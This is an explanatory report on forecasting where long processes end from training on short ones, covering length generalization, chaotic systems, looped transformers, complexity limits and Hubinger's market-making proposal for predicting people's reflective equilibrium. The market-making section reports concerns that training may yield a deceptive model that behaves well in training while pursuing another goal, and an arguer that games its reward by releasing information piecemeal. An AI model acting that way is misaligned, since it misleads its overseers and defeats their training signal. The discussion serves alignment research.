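# Predicting the endpoints of processes longer than any seen in training

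## Processes, endpoints and horizons

Endpoint prediction means forecasting where a multi-step process ends, given where it starts. A machine-learning model can learn to do this from examples, such as puzzles paired with their solutions or physical systems paired with the state they settle into. The examples tend to be of short processes, because long ones take more resources to run and record. Length generalization is a model's ability to stay correct on inputs or processes longer than those in its training data.

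The case behind this report concerns human judgment. Suppose a model learns from records of people thinking about questions for ten minutes each, and must then predict what those people would conclude after thinking for three years, about 158,000 times as long. No collection of three-year deliberations exists to train the model on, and checking a single answer would take three years. The model might still be right if long thought consists of the same steps as short thought and the model has learned those steps.

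### A process in numbers

Here, a process is a sequence of states in which a transition rule determines each state from the one before. A state is the information the rule uses to determine the next state. For example, suppose the states are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, and the rule is to multiply by 5, add 1, and take the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 3, multiplying and adding gives 16, so the next state is 0. The three states after that are 1, 6 and 7.

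The endpoint is the state a process is in when it stops, either after a set number of steps or because it no longer changes. For example, a process that starts at 3 and adds 1 at each step, with a limit of four steps, has the endpoint 7. The training horizon is the largest number of steps in any process the model was trained on. If the longest training process has four steps, the training horizon is four, and a question about the fortieth step is well beyond it.

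Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, use a rule of this form, except that each step has its own multiplier and the input lists the multipliers in order. Their networks receive the starting number and the list, and are trained to predict only the final answer. The researchers use the true intermediate numbers only after training, to examine what the network computes before reaching its answer. In another of their tasks, a walk through a graph of entities and relations, the longest training example takes 11 steps and the test questions extend to 14 and beyond.

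### Three targets

A question about where a process ends up can have any of three targets. One is the state after a stated number of steps, like the 7 above. Such a question has an answer even if the process would keep changing afterwards. Under the multiply-by-5 rule, for example, the sequence visits all eight numbers, returns to 3 and repeats, so the answer depends on the exact number of steps.

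If we replace the 5 with a 2, the process goes from 4 to 1, then 3, then 7, and stays at 7, because twice 7 plus 1 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 7. Every other starting number also leads to 7 within three steps. The process has then converged, meaning that further steps no longer change the state, and we can predict the converged state without knowing the number of steps.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a converged state as its training target. The task is to work out which points in a graph are connected by a path. The process starts with an amount of 1 on one point and 0 on the rest, and at every step linked points even out part of the difference between them. For three points in a row, the amounts go from 1, 0, 0 to 0.75, 0.25, 0, then to 0.625, 0.3125, 0.0625, and each approaches a third. A point with no path to the starting point stays at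 zero however long the process runs, so the limit shows which points the starting point is connected to. The amounts never exactly reach a third, so convergence in cases like this means that the remaining changes are too small to matter.

Some processes neither stop nor settle, and for these the sensible target is often their long-run statistics, meaning how much of the time the process spends in each kind of state. Under the multiply-by-5 rule, the process spends an eighth of its time on each number. These statistics matter more in chaotic systems, which follow fixed rules without randomness but magnify tiny differences. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, illustrate this magnification with the Lorenz system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos. They run it twice, changing one starting coordinate from 20.0 to 20.1, and the two runs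 soon bear little resemblance to each other.

The rate of separation is called the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. While a difference is small, it grows on average like e^(λt), where t is time. A negative λ means disturbances die out and the system settles to a fixed point. A λ of zero goes with a repeating cycle, and a positive λ typically goes with chaos. For the Lorenz system, λ is about 0.9, so an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1.1 units of time. This span is called the Lyapunov time. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely therefore extends a usable forecast by only about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however precise the measurement already was.

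Better training cannot remove this limit. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) explains that, because of chaos, no bound on the error of exact forecasts can hold for all time. It also proves that, under suitable conditions, forecasts of the distribution of states can stay accurate over arbitrarily long horizons. Tests of learned simulators treat these two kinds of forecast separately. In *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026), each model runs from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times. The researchers discard the first five Lyapunov times of each run, pool the remaining 450,000 states, and compare them with an equally large pool from a high-accuracy numerical solution. A model can do well on this comparison without correctly predicting the state of a particular run at a particular time.

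The distinction applies to people as well. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective is Needed to Advance Time Series Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a patient with long Covid, whose long-term trend in well-being matters more than the daily ups and downs. For a person reflecting on her views, "what would she think after three years?" is about her state after a stated time, while "what would she think once no further argument would move her?" is about a converged state, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. *AI safety via market making*, a proposal for training AI systems, aims at this kind of equilibrium. One model predicts what a person will finally think, a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction, and the exchange continues until the predictions stop changing. However, a given person's views may never settle. If they kept circling, there would be no converged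 state, and a forecaster could at most predict how often she would hold each view.

### The models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights gradually so that the network's outputs on the training examples get closer to the correct ones. Today's language models use a type of network called a transformer. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in each layer every token's representation can draw on those of other tokens.

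A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, point out that this also fixes how many operations it can carry out one after another in a single pass. A forty-layer transformer can't compute the endpoint of a process of a thousand dependent steps in one pass unless there is a shortcut to the endpoint.

Writing out reasoning loosens the limit. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes down intermediate results can keep computing as long as it keeps writing. Yuan and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer of constant depth, allowed to write T steps, can reproduce any logic circuit with T gates. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

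A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for more repetitions after training than during it. Liang and colleagues count repetitions separately from steps of the process, because each repetition updates every position in the input at once and may not correspond to a single step.

### Rollout and direct prediction

There are two basic ways to forecast an endpoint. In a rollout, the model learns a single step and applies it repeatedly, using each output as the next input. In direct prediction, the model predicts the endpoint from the starting state without producing the states in between.

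Rollout and direct prediction need different training data. Rollout needs pairs of neighbouring states, which even short processes supply in quantity if their intermediate states were recorded. Direct prediction needs only starting states paired with endpoints, preferably as many steps apart as the user will ask about. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (Potapov, 2026) provides both kinds of data for one small maze world. Some examples give a map and one move, with the resulting position as the answer. Others give the starting map and a list of one, two, four or eight moves, with only the final position as the answer. With four possible moves at each step, there are 65,536 different lists of eight moves for every maze, so memorizing where each list leads quickly becomes impractical.

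A rollout is attractive here because it can always run for longer, but its errors accumulate, and how badly depends on the process. Suppose a quantity shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and the model has learned 0.91. Starting from 1, both the true value and the forecast are close to zero after fifty steps, so the error hardly matters. If the true factor is 1.1 and the model has learned 1.11, the true value after fifty steps is about 117 and the forecast is about 185.

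Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, worked out the trade-off for stable linear systems, where each state is a fixed matrix times the last one plus inputs and noise. When the model observes the whole state and data are plentiful, rolling out a one-step model gives the lowest error. Direct prediction does worse because it has to estimate a separate map for every distance, which means more parameters. When part of the state is hidden, direct prediction can do better because it can be considerably less biased. For example, a photograph of a moving ball shows its position but not its velocity, so no rule can reliably predict the next photograph from that one alone, and applying a poor rule repeatedly increases the error. Predicting reflection involves a similar problem, because a transcript of someone's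 thoughts is surely a partial view of the state of their mind. But direct prediction requires training examples at the longer distance, and there are none for three years of thought.

Written-out reasoning resembles a rollout in text and has similar weaknesses. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan trained language models to judge whether statements in logic are true. Some learned to write a proof first, and others to answer at once. All were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested on statements with longer ones. Writing the proof generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a family of statements with very long proofs, the models that answered at once did better, by as much as 50 percentage points at one model size. One serious problem was that the proof-writing models often failed to finish.

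Running past the training horizon often causes a distribution shift, a difference between the states a model is given in use and those in its training data. However, a longer run does not always reach new states. The multiply-by-5 rule has only eight states, so eight one-step examples cover a run of any length, whereas a process that counts upwards keeps reaching new numbers. Errors in a rollout can also cause a shift, when one wrong output leads to a state the true process would never have entered.

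*On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (2026) compares a transformer with a state-space model, a network that carries a running summary forward from step to step. Both learned to track randomly generated systems over 30 steps and then had to track new systems, generated in the same way, over 50. They performed alike up to step 30, the training horizon. After that, the transformer's error rose clearly, while the state-space model's stayed comparatively stable.

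### Longer processes, longer texts and larger problems

"Longer" can mean more steps or more text, and it is easy to confuse the two in experiments. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked language models whether a query follows from a list of facts and rules. Some queries needed a longer chain of rules than others. In their main dataset, longer chains came with longer lists (correlation 0.97). In a first statistical analysis, text length accounted for nearly all the difficulty.

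They then built a second dataset in which every query about a given list used the same text, with a median of 2,604 tokens, and only the length of the chain varied. Average accuracy across four models fell from 85.5% when the answer was stated outright to 68.3% when it took a chain of ten rules, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on answers stated outright was 99.1% when the list was only 133 tokens long. Longer text and longer chains therefore lowered accuracy to a comparable degree, which the first dataset could not have shown.

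A problem can also grow without its process getting longer. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be equal, but many blanks in the easy puzzles can be filled in at the same time, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others. They call the easy stack wide and the hard puzzle deep, and adding processors speeds up only the wide problem.

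In a graph of a thousand points linked in a ring, finding out whether a point has a red neighbour takes one step of message passing, as it would in a ring of ten. Finding out whether there is a red point anywhere takes up to 500 steps, and the number grows with the ring. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) sorts graph tasks by whether the distance information must travel stays bounded as the graph grows, grows slowly, or grows in proportion to the graph's diameter. Good results on bigger graphs are evidence about longer processes only when that distance grows.

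### Evidence with checkable endpoints

Most of the evidence in the following sections comes from algorithms, AI agents and physical simulation, because researchers in these areas can find out what the right endpoint was. Al-Negheimish and colleagues confirmed their answers with an ordinary Prolog interpreter, which needed half a second for even the largest problems. In Potapov's mazes, a predicted position counts as correct only if it matches the true one exactly. Researchers can run an agent's program against tests, and they can compare a learned simulator with a careful numerical solution. In each case, they can train on short processes, test on long ones, and see where the forecasts begin to fail.

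Reflection differs from an algorithm in ways that could make its endpoint harder or easier to predict. An algorithm has one fixed rule and a state that can be written down in full. Three years of a person's thinking may have neither, so success at predicting algorithms doesn't guarantee success at predicting people. But people also notice and correct some of their mistakes. Under the multiply-by-5 rule, a single slip throws off every later number, while under the multiply-by-2 rule it disappears within three steps, and nobody knows which rule long reflection resembles more.

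## Why short processes do not settle which rule a model has learned

Even if a person's views reliably settle after enough thought, a model trained on short deliberations may fail to predict where they settle. Several rules can give the same answers on every short process but different answers on long ones, so training on the short ones can't distinguish between the rules. A 2020 discussion in the comments on *AI safety via market making* raised this problem for human reflection in particular.

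### How market making works

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger based market making on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. In market making, only one model, the arguer, writes arguments. It tries to move a person as far as possible from the final view that the other model, the predictor, forecast.

For a yes-or-no question, the predictor estimates the probability that the person will finally give to "yes", say 60%. The arguer writes an argument against that estimate, the predictor reads it and gives a new estimate, and the arguer then argues against the new one. They continue until the estimate stops changing. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training pushes each of the predictor's estimates towards that final probability and rewards the arguer according to how far each argument moved the estimate.

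The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens ("yes" shares) or if it doesn't ("no" shares). Suppose yes shares cost $0.60, no shares cost $0.40, and a trader with $6 can influence the event. If she can raise its probability to 0.9, she buys ten yes shares, worth $9 on average, and gains $3. If she can lower it to 0.2, she buys fifteen no shares, worth $12 on average, and gains $6. She can profit by moving the probability in either direction, so a stable price suggests that nothing she could do would move it much. In Hubinger's version, the trader's actions are arguments and the event is the person's final answer, so a stable estimate approximates the person's reflective equilibrium.

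The scheme requires both models to be myopic, meaning each tries to do well only in the current round. An arguer that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger also suggested letting the arguer question earlier versions of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it could expose their lies and remove the incentive to lie.

After training, the developers discard the arguer and keep the predictor, which answers users' questions without reading any arguments. It therefore directly predicts a converged state, and everything it has learned about convergence from this procedure comes from questions that converged during training.

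### A question slower than any in training

A commenter asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes a person much longer to settle than anything in its training set. The commenter compared this to asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People still haven't settled that question after hundreds of years of thought, partly because they don't fully understand when it is rational to vote, or what stops bad ideas from spreading widely under free speech.

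Which rule the predictor learns might depend on how each training run ends. If every run ends after a fixed number of rounds, the person's final answer to a slow question is whatever she happens to think at that point. The commenter thought this could be essentially random, depending on her background beliefs and psychology, and the predictor would learn to forecast it. Alternatively, each run could continue until the estimate converges, and questions that take too long could be dropped. Every answer in the training data would then be a settled one, but this does not show whether the predictor would also forecast the settled view on questions slow enough to have been dropped.

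Hubinger replied that convergence was the stopping condition he had in mind. He couldn't say what the predictor would do on slower questions, because that depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows. He thought the closest available method was to assume that training finds the simplest model that fits the data, and then work out how that model would behave elsewhere. He found the results discouraging, because they generally pointed to a deceptive model, which behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal, or at least to something other than the intended model. An overseer that inspects the model's internal workings during training might still be able to steer it towards the intended one.

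The commenter then asked about a predictor that has learned to forecast the person's view after N rounds, where N is larger than the number of rounds any training question needed. Hubinger called this an inner alignment failure, though he added that the distinction between inner and outer alignment was murky. Outer alignment concerns whether a model that met the training objective perfectly would do what its designers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained model actually pursues that objective. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger described the research behind the term as a study of what happens when a trained model is itself searching for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

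An N-round predictor doesn't have to search for anything, and if N is large enough, its training error is practically the same as the intended model's. Training for longer on the same questions wouldn't help, because the two rules give the same answer to all of them.

The commenter was mainly worried about urgent decisions, such as whether to join a proposed system of government run by AI. People might need orders of magnitude longer to settle such a question than any question in training took. Hubinger guessed that current methods, scaled up, would produce a deceptive model. If the model wasn't deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd proxy for the person's settled view. He guessed at a number of rounds only on the further assumption that the model really did report her view after some number of them. He thought a finite cutoff was probably not the simplest option, and that the model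 might instead average over exponentially distributed stopping times. For urgent decisions, he preferred that people avoid irreversible choices while they are still working things out, but acknowledged that this might not be realistic.

### Three rules in a worked example

The exchange leaves three candidates for what a non-deceptive predictor has learned: the person's view at convergence, her view after a fixed number of rounds, or an average over random stopping times. These can differ widely. Suppose that on every training question, each round of argument removes 30% of the remaining distance between the person's current view and her final one, so the distance falls below 1% of the original after 13 rounds. If each round removes only 1% on a question that a user asks later, getting equally close takes 459 rounds.

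If each round multiplies the distance to the final view by r, the fraction remaining after n rounds is r^n. In training, 0.7^50 is less than a ten-millionth, so a predictor of the view after 50 rounds gives the final view almost exactly. On the slow question, 0.99^50 is about 0.605, so its prediction covers only 39% of the distance to the person's final view.

Suppose the process stops at random, with the same probability q of ending after every round. The number of rounds then follows a geometric distribution, the whole-number counterpart of the exponential distribution Hubinger mentioned. The average share of the distance covered is (1 − r) / (1 − (1 − q)r). With q at 1/50, the mean is 50 rounds, and the forecast covers 96% of the distance in training and 34% on the slow question. The table also includes a 13-round cutoff and random stopping with a longer mean.

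| Rule the predictor has learned | Distance covered in training (factor 0.7) | Distance covered on the slow question (factor 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| View at convergence | 100% | 100% |
| View after 13 rounds | 99% | 12% |
| View after 50 rounds | over 99.99% | 39% |
| Random stopping, mean of 50 rounds | 96% | 34% |
| Random stopping, mean of 231 rounds | 99% | 70% |

Suppose a person starts out thinking a statement is 20% likely to be true and would end up at 80%. On the slow question, the 50-round predictor gives 44% and the random-stopping predictor with a mean of 50 gives 40%. Both forecasts wrongly have the person ending up thinking the statement is probably false, and a user cannot tell from the number alone that it leaves out most of the change.

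Accurate training data constrain random stopping more tightly than they constrain a fixed cutoff. With a mean of 50 rounds, random stopping falls about 4% short on every training question, and training on enough data should correct such a consistent error. Random stopping gets within 1% in training only if the mean is at least 231 rounds, and at 231 its forecast goes 70% of the way to the endpoint on the slow question. A fixed cutoff gets within 1% at 13 rounds, where its forecast goes only 12% of the way. This is because random stopping always has some chance of ending in the first few rounds, before even a fast question has settled. So if Hubinger's guess about random stopping was right, better data on short processes would improve the long forecasts to some extent. Some researchers train looped networks with a random number of repetitions.

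Dropping slow questions avoids teaching the predictor a cutoff explicitly. However, it also removes the questions on which a cutoff would cause errors.

A view can keep moving by the same amount until the process ends, as another commenter's example shows. A person has to say how many of a set of flipped coins came up heads, but she can look at only one coin at a time. She counts each coin she hasn't seen as half a head. If the arguer shows her one coin per round, her estimate moves by half a head each round and settles only when she has seen them all. Suppose 700 of 1,000 coins are heads. After 50 rounds she has seen about 35 heads, and she counts the other 950 coins as 475, so her estimate is about 510. A 50-round predictor would give this figure instead of 700, even though it would have been exactly right on every question with up to 50 coins. But the predictor can see all the coins at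 once, so it could also learn to count the heads, which works for any number of coins.

### Whether simplicity favours the right rule

Counting heads is a simple rule in any reasonable sense. For slow questions about values or politics, it is much less clear which of the three rules is simplest, because that depends on the language they are written in. Hubinger has measured simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that a network's weights implement. In an ordinary programming language, "repeat 50 times" is short, and the number 50 takes only six binary digits. "Repeat until nothing changes" doesn't need that number, but it does need code to store the previous view, compare it with the new one and set how small a difference counts as none. Random stopping needs a probability and some way to average over the possible stopping times. In a language with a built-in command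 for solving equations, the convergence rule, "find the view that one more round would leave unchanged", might well be the shortest.

By a standard theorem, the shortest programs for a task in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. But a translator can easily be thousands of digits long, and the programs for these three rules probably differ by a few dozen digits, so the theorem doesn't settle which rule is simplest.

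Neural networks aren't written in a programming language. If a standard transformer answers in one pass and works through the rounds one by one, its fixed number of layers imposes a cutoff, whether or not a cutoff is simple. There may even be some pressure towards a low cutoff, which would favour the rule with the worst forecast in the table. In the worked example, rounds after the thirteenth improve the training forecasts by less than 1%, and the layers that compute them might reduce error more by doing something else.

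Hubinger's guess is more plausible for models that write out their reasoning, since they can reason for as long as a question seems to require. Tillman (2026) reports that some AI models now keep improving when given far more computation than they ever used on a single task in training. This is evidence against a hard limit on how long those models can usefully reason. But a model could use the extra computation to work out more carefully what a person would think after 50 rounds, so the improvement doesn't show which endpoint the model is forecasting.

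It is also unclear how strongly training favours short programs. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce error, so it may produce a longer rule that can be built up gradually rather than a shorter one that can't. A cutoff looks easy to build up because, in the worked example, each additional round the network learns to compute removes 30% of the remaining error, until almost none is left. A test for convergence might be harder to reach this way, because it is of little use until the network can compute many rounds.

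The same ambiguity arises when developers try to train honest models. A model trained on questions that people can answer confidently might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to say whatever a person would say. The two rules give different answers only on questions where people would be misled. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with the researcher Paul Christiano, examines a proposal for getting the honest model and identifies many problems with it.

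Researchers could test for low cutoffs by training a predictor only on questions that settle within five rounds and testing it on questions that take thirteen. Failure would show that it hadn't learned the convergence rule, but a predictor with a cutoff of 50 would pass. Longer tests would rule out higher cutoffs, but only up to the length of the longest recorded deliberation. For some classes of rules, no algorithm can compute how long the examples would need to be to identify the right one.

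### Building long questions out of short ones

Another part of the discussion suggests a way around the problem, at least for some questions. A commenter objected that market making would be slow at tasks like adding a long list of numbers. If the person can add only two numbers at a time, she has no reason to trust a claim about the sum of half the list, so the arguer has to take her through it piece by piece.

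Hubinger's solution was to let arguments quote the predictor's answers to smaller questions. The person accepts only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the arguer can point out that the sum is that number. For a longer list, the arguer can point out that the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second half, and that x + y = z. The person can check the addition herself.

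Suppose the predictor is right about all lists shorter than a given length. If it gives the wrong sum for a list of that length, the arguer can correct it with a single argument, so only the correct sum is stable. The predictor must also be right about lists with one number, so by induction it is right about lists of any length. In theory, a list of a thousand numbers then settles as quickly as a list of two.

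If difficult moral and political questions could be split up in the same way, three years of thought might become many ten-minute questions, all within the training horizon. The commenter doubted that this works in general, because it often isn't clear what the smaller question would be. Without a clear order from small to large, the predictor's mistakes can support each other. For example, the arguer could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that claim by citing the first. Hubinger agreed that people would have to break problems into parts that are actually smaller. He thought this was possible in theory for anything computable, but the commenter replied that people wouldn't manage it in practice.

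The proof also assumes that the predictor is always right about shorter lists. As another commenter pointed out, a predictor that is sometimes wrong is more likely to make a mistake somewhere as the list grows. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If each addition has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%.

### Market making with language models

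The coin example led to a further disagreement about whether training would produce stable predictions. Once the predictor gives the right answer from the start, no argument changes its answer and the arguer earns nothing. The commenter argued that the arguer would do better by sometimes staying silent at random, so that the predictor couldn't know what the person would read. Hubinger answered that a properly myopic arguer would take the current predictor as given and wouldn't use such a strategy. The commenter still guessed that the training scheme wouldn't converge on the truth, and considered simulating the coin example to find out.

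Follow-up work has been sparse. The AI Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page lists only three posts, including the original proposal. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment with language models. It used two copies of the same model, one as predictor and one as arguer, and tested models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The questions came from existing collections on common misconceptions, everyday ethical dilemmas, justice, moral intuitions and common sense. The predictor gave a probability and its reasoning, the arguer wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and the predictor answered again after reading it.

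Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the predictor's first and last answers. The Qwen models improved most, by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the collection. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on common misconceptions and lost 1 point on justice, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, became less accurate on four of the five collections. Exchanging arguments therefore helped some models correct their answers. However, the researchers prompted existing models rather than training a predictor on the outcomes. They also scored the answers against each collection's labels, so the experiment didn't measure how well a model predicts what a person would conclude after hearing the arguments.

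The experiment didn't test longer convergence either. Each exchange ended after at most ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Slow movement can easily meet that condition before the probabilities converge. In the worked example, the person's view on the slow question starts at 20% and then moves to 20.6% and 21.2%. If the predictor's answers followed the same path, the exchange would end at the third answer, 59 percentage points short of the endpoint. On a training question with the same start and end, it would end at the fifth answer, at 66%.

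A developer who used this rule to build a training set would include the slow questions as settled, with the wrong answers. A stricter threshold would help, but it would have to be very strict. If the distance to the endpoint is multiplied by 0.99 each round, the remaining distance is 99 times the last change, so a view that moved by 0.1 percentage points in the last round still has almost 10 percentage points to go.

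## When an endpoint can be found without taking every step

A shortcut is a computation that gives the right endpoint without following every step of the process. In the coin example, the predictor could use one by counting all the heads at once. A predictor with a good shortcut doesn't pass through the intermediate states, so errors can't build up there. Some processes have shortcuts, and for others there are good reasons to think none exists.

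### Repeating the same step

The rule "add 5 modulo 12" adds 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12, like moving the hour hand of a clock forward five hours. Starting from 3, the state after 1,000 steps is the remainder when 3 + 1,000 × 5 = 5,003 is divided by 12, which is 11. In general, adding k modulo m for H steps takes the state s to (s + Hk) modulo m. One multiplication replaces the H steps, so a process of a million steps needs arithmetic with only a few more digits than a process of ten.

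The multiply-by-5 rule also has a shortcut. It repeats every eight steps, so 1,003 steps from 3 lead to the same state as three steps, which is 6. Any fixed rule with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state and then cycle, but the cycle may be too long to be useful. A state of 100 binary digits has about 10^30 possible values, and the process could visit most of them before it repeats.

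### Processes that forget where they started

Often each step also depends on a new input, as in the task where every step has its own multiplier. Suppose the rule is to multiply by the next number in a list, add 1, and keep the remainder modulo 6. If the next multiplier is 2, the six possible states lead to only three: 0 and 3 go to 1, 1 and 4 go to 3, and 2 and 5 go to 5. If the multiplier after that is 3, then 1, 3 and 5 all go to 4. This is because 3(2s + 1) + 1 = 6s + 4, which leaves a remainder of 4 for any starting state s. The process is therefore at 4 after these two steps wherever it was before them, and nothing earlier in the list can affect the endpoint.

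The starting state no longer affects the endpoint once the product of the multipliers is divisible by 6. A model that reads only the last few multipliers can therefore be right about a list of any length, as long as their product meets this condition. If the multipliers are random numbers from 0 to 5, the product of the last ten fails to meet it about 1.8% of the time, and the product of the last twenty about 0.03% of the time, however long the list is. A model that correctly works through the last twenty multipliers would be almost as reliable on a list of a million as on a list of twenty.

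With modulus 7 and multipliers from 1 to 6, each step sends different states to different states, because 7 is prime. The seven possible starting states therefore still lead to seven different endpoints after a million steps. A model that reads only the last twenty multipliers would be right about one time in seven, no better than guessing.

Liang and colleagues describe the difference by counting how many endpoints are still possible given the remaining steps. When only a 2 and then a 3 remain in the modulo 6 process, there is one possible endpoint, so a model can predict it without tracking the current state. With modulus 7, there are always seven possible endpoints. Their looped networks handled longer lists more often when the modulus was composite.

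A process can have a different kind of shortcut even if its endpoint always depends on its starting state. With modulus 7, the endpoint is the starting state times all the multipliers, plus a sum in which each step contributes the product of all later multipliers. Every multiplier from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7 (2 is 3², for example, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2), so the products can be found by adding exponents. A network could add up the exponents for every position in the list at once, turn the totals back into products, and add those products. This takes the same few stages for a list of any length.

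### Permutations of five objects

For a transformer, the important measure of a shortcut is its depth, the number of operations that must run one after another. Depth can grow with the length of the process, for example when each step is a permutation, or rearrangement.

Five cups in a row can be arranged in 120 ways, and each shuffle turns one arrangement into another. The task is to say where the cups are after H shuffles. *Debugging code world models* (2026) poses the same task using a program that rearranges the values of five variables. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that a video of moving objects can encode this task.

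Following the cups takes H steps in a row, but grouping the shuffles is faster. We can work out the combined effect of the third and fourth shuffles without knowing where any cup is at that point. With eight shuffles, we can combine four pairs at the same time, then combine the four results in two pairs, and then combine the last two, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. Each round halves the number of shuffles left, so H shuffles take about log₂ H rounds, which is 10 for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. There are still H − 1 combinations in total, but most of them happen in parallel.

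Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can use this method for every process with a finite set of states and inputs. Each input has a table listing where every state goes next, and combining two tables gives a third of the same size. The width of one part of their network grows with the square of the number of states. This is manageable for 120 arrangements of cups but impractical for a computer memory of 100 bits, whose table would have about 10^30 rows.

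A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, while log H grows with H. Liu and colleagues show that networks of fixed depth can still follow a large class of processes, which mathematicians call solvable, at any length. The proof breaks each process into two kinds of parts: counters that wrap round like a clock, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A network can read a counter by adding up all its inputs at once, and a memory cell by finding the latest input that changed it. The number of stages this takes depends on the number of states, not on the length of the process. The modulus 7 process is solvable, and so is a walk along a corridor in which moves into the end walls have no effect. Two layers are enough for the walk.

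Permutations of up to four objects are also solvable, but permutations of five are not, because the 60 that consist of an even number of swaps can't be broken down into simpler counters. This is also why fifth-degree equations have no general formula in terms of roots.

The belief that fixed-depth transformers can't follow these permutations at every length rests on a conjecture about two classes of problems:

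- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, where a gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) connects this result to later work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who showed in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰. In 2024, they and Jackson Petty extended this limit to state-space models such as Mamba. If one of these models could follow the five cups through a list of any length, every problem in NC¹ would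 be in TC⁰. Complexity theorists think this is false, but nobody has proved that it is.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that the converse also holds, so the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that TC⁰ circuits can't compose the 60 even permutations. A proof about transformers alone might be easier, since they may not be able to do everything these circuits can. The paper also shows that, under a version of the conjecture, the problem is hard on average, not only for specially chosen lists.

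According to *M²RNN* (2026), tracking a chess position from a list of moves, or working out what a program does, is at least as hard as composing the permutations of shuffled cups. The paper concludes that transformers that don't write out their reasoning can't do such tasks, although this too depends on the unproved conjecture.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't rule out success at any particular length. If each round of grouping took two layers, a 40-layer transformer could do 20 rounds, enough to compose 2^20, or about a million, permutations. So if a network that deep fails at length 50, the failure must have some other explanation.

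### Rule 110 and computational irreducibility

Grouping works for the cups because they have only 120 arrangements. It doesn't work nearly as well for Rule 110, even though Rule 110 is a simple process. Each state is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and all the cells change at once. A cell containing 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours contain 1, and a cell containing 0 becomes 1 only if its right-hand neighbour contains 1.

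A table can still save some steps. A cell's value two steps from now depends on five cells of the current row, so a table with 32 entries lets us take two steps at a time. Taking ten steps at a time needs 21 cells and about two million entries, and each further step makes the table four times as large.

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation a computer can, if the starting row encodes the program. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that it can do so efficiently. A general method for predicting Rule 110 would therefore predict the output of any program.

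The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s for processes whose outcome nobody can find substantially faster than by running them. Mathematicians have proved something narrower than the common claim that irreducibility makes complex systems unpredictable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every starting row of Rule 110, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Both results concern processes without a time limit. The state after a given number of steps can always be computed by running the process.

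The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, implies that no method can always find the state of a process like Rule 110 after H steps in a time that grows only like some fixed power of the number of digits in H. Multiplication gave a shortcut of this size for adding k modulo m. The theorem still allows smaller speed-ups, and it doesn't rule out many processors working together to reach the answer in far fewer rounds than H. Complexity theorists doubt that this is possible, because every problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently would then allow a similar speed-up, but its impossibility is another unproved assumption.

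These results also concern methods that work for every starting row, but many rows are easy to predict. A row of 0s never changes, and a row of 1s turns into 0s after one step. Even for a hard row, some features may be easy to predict, such as roughly how many cells contain 1.

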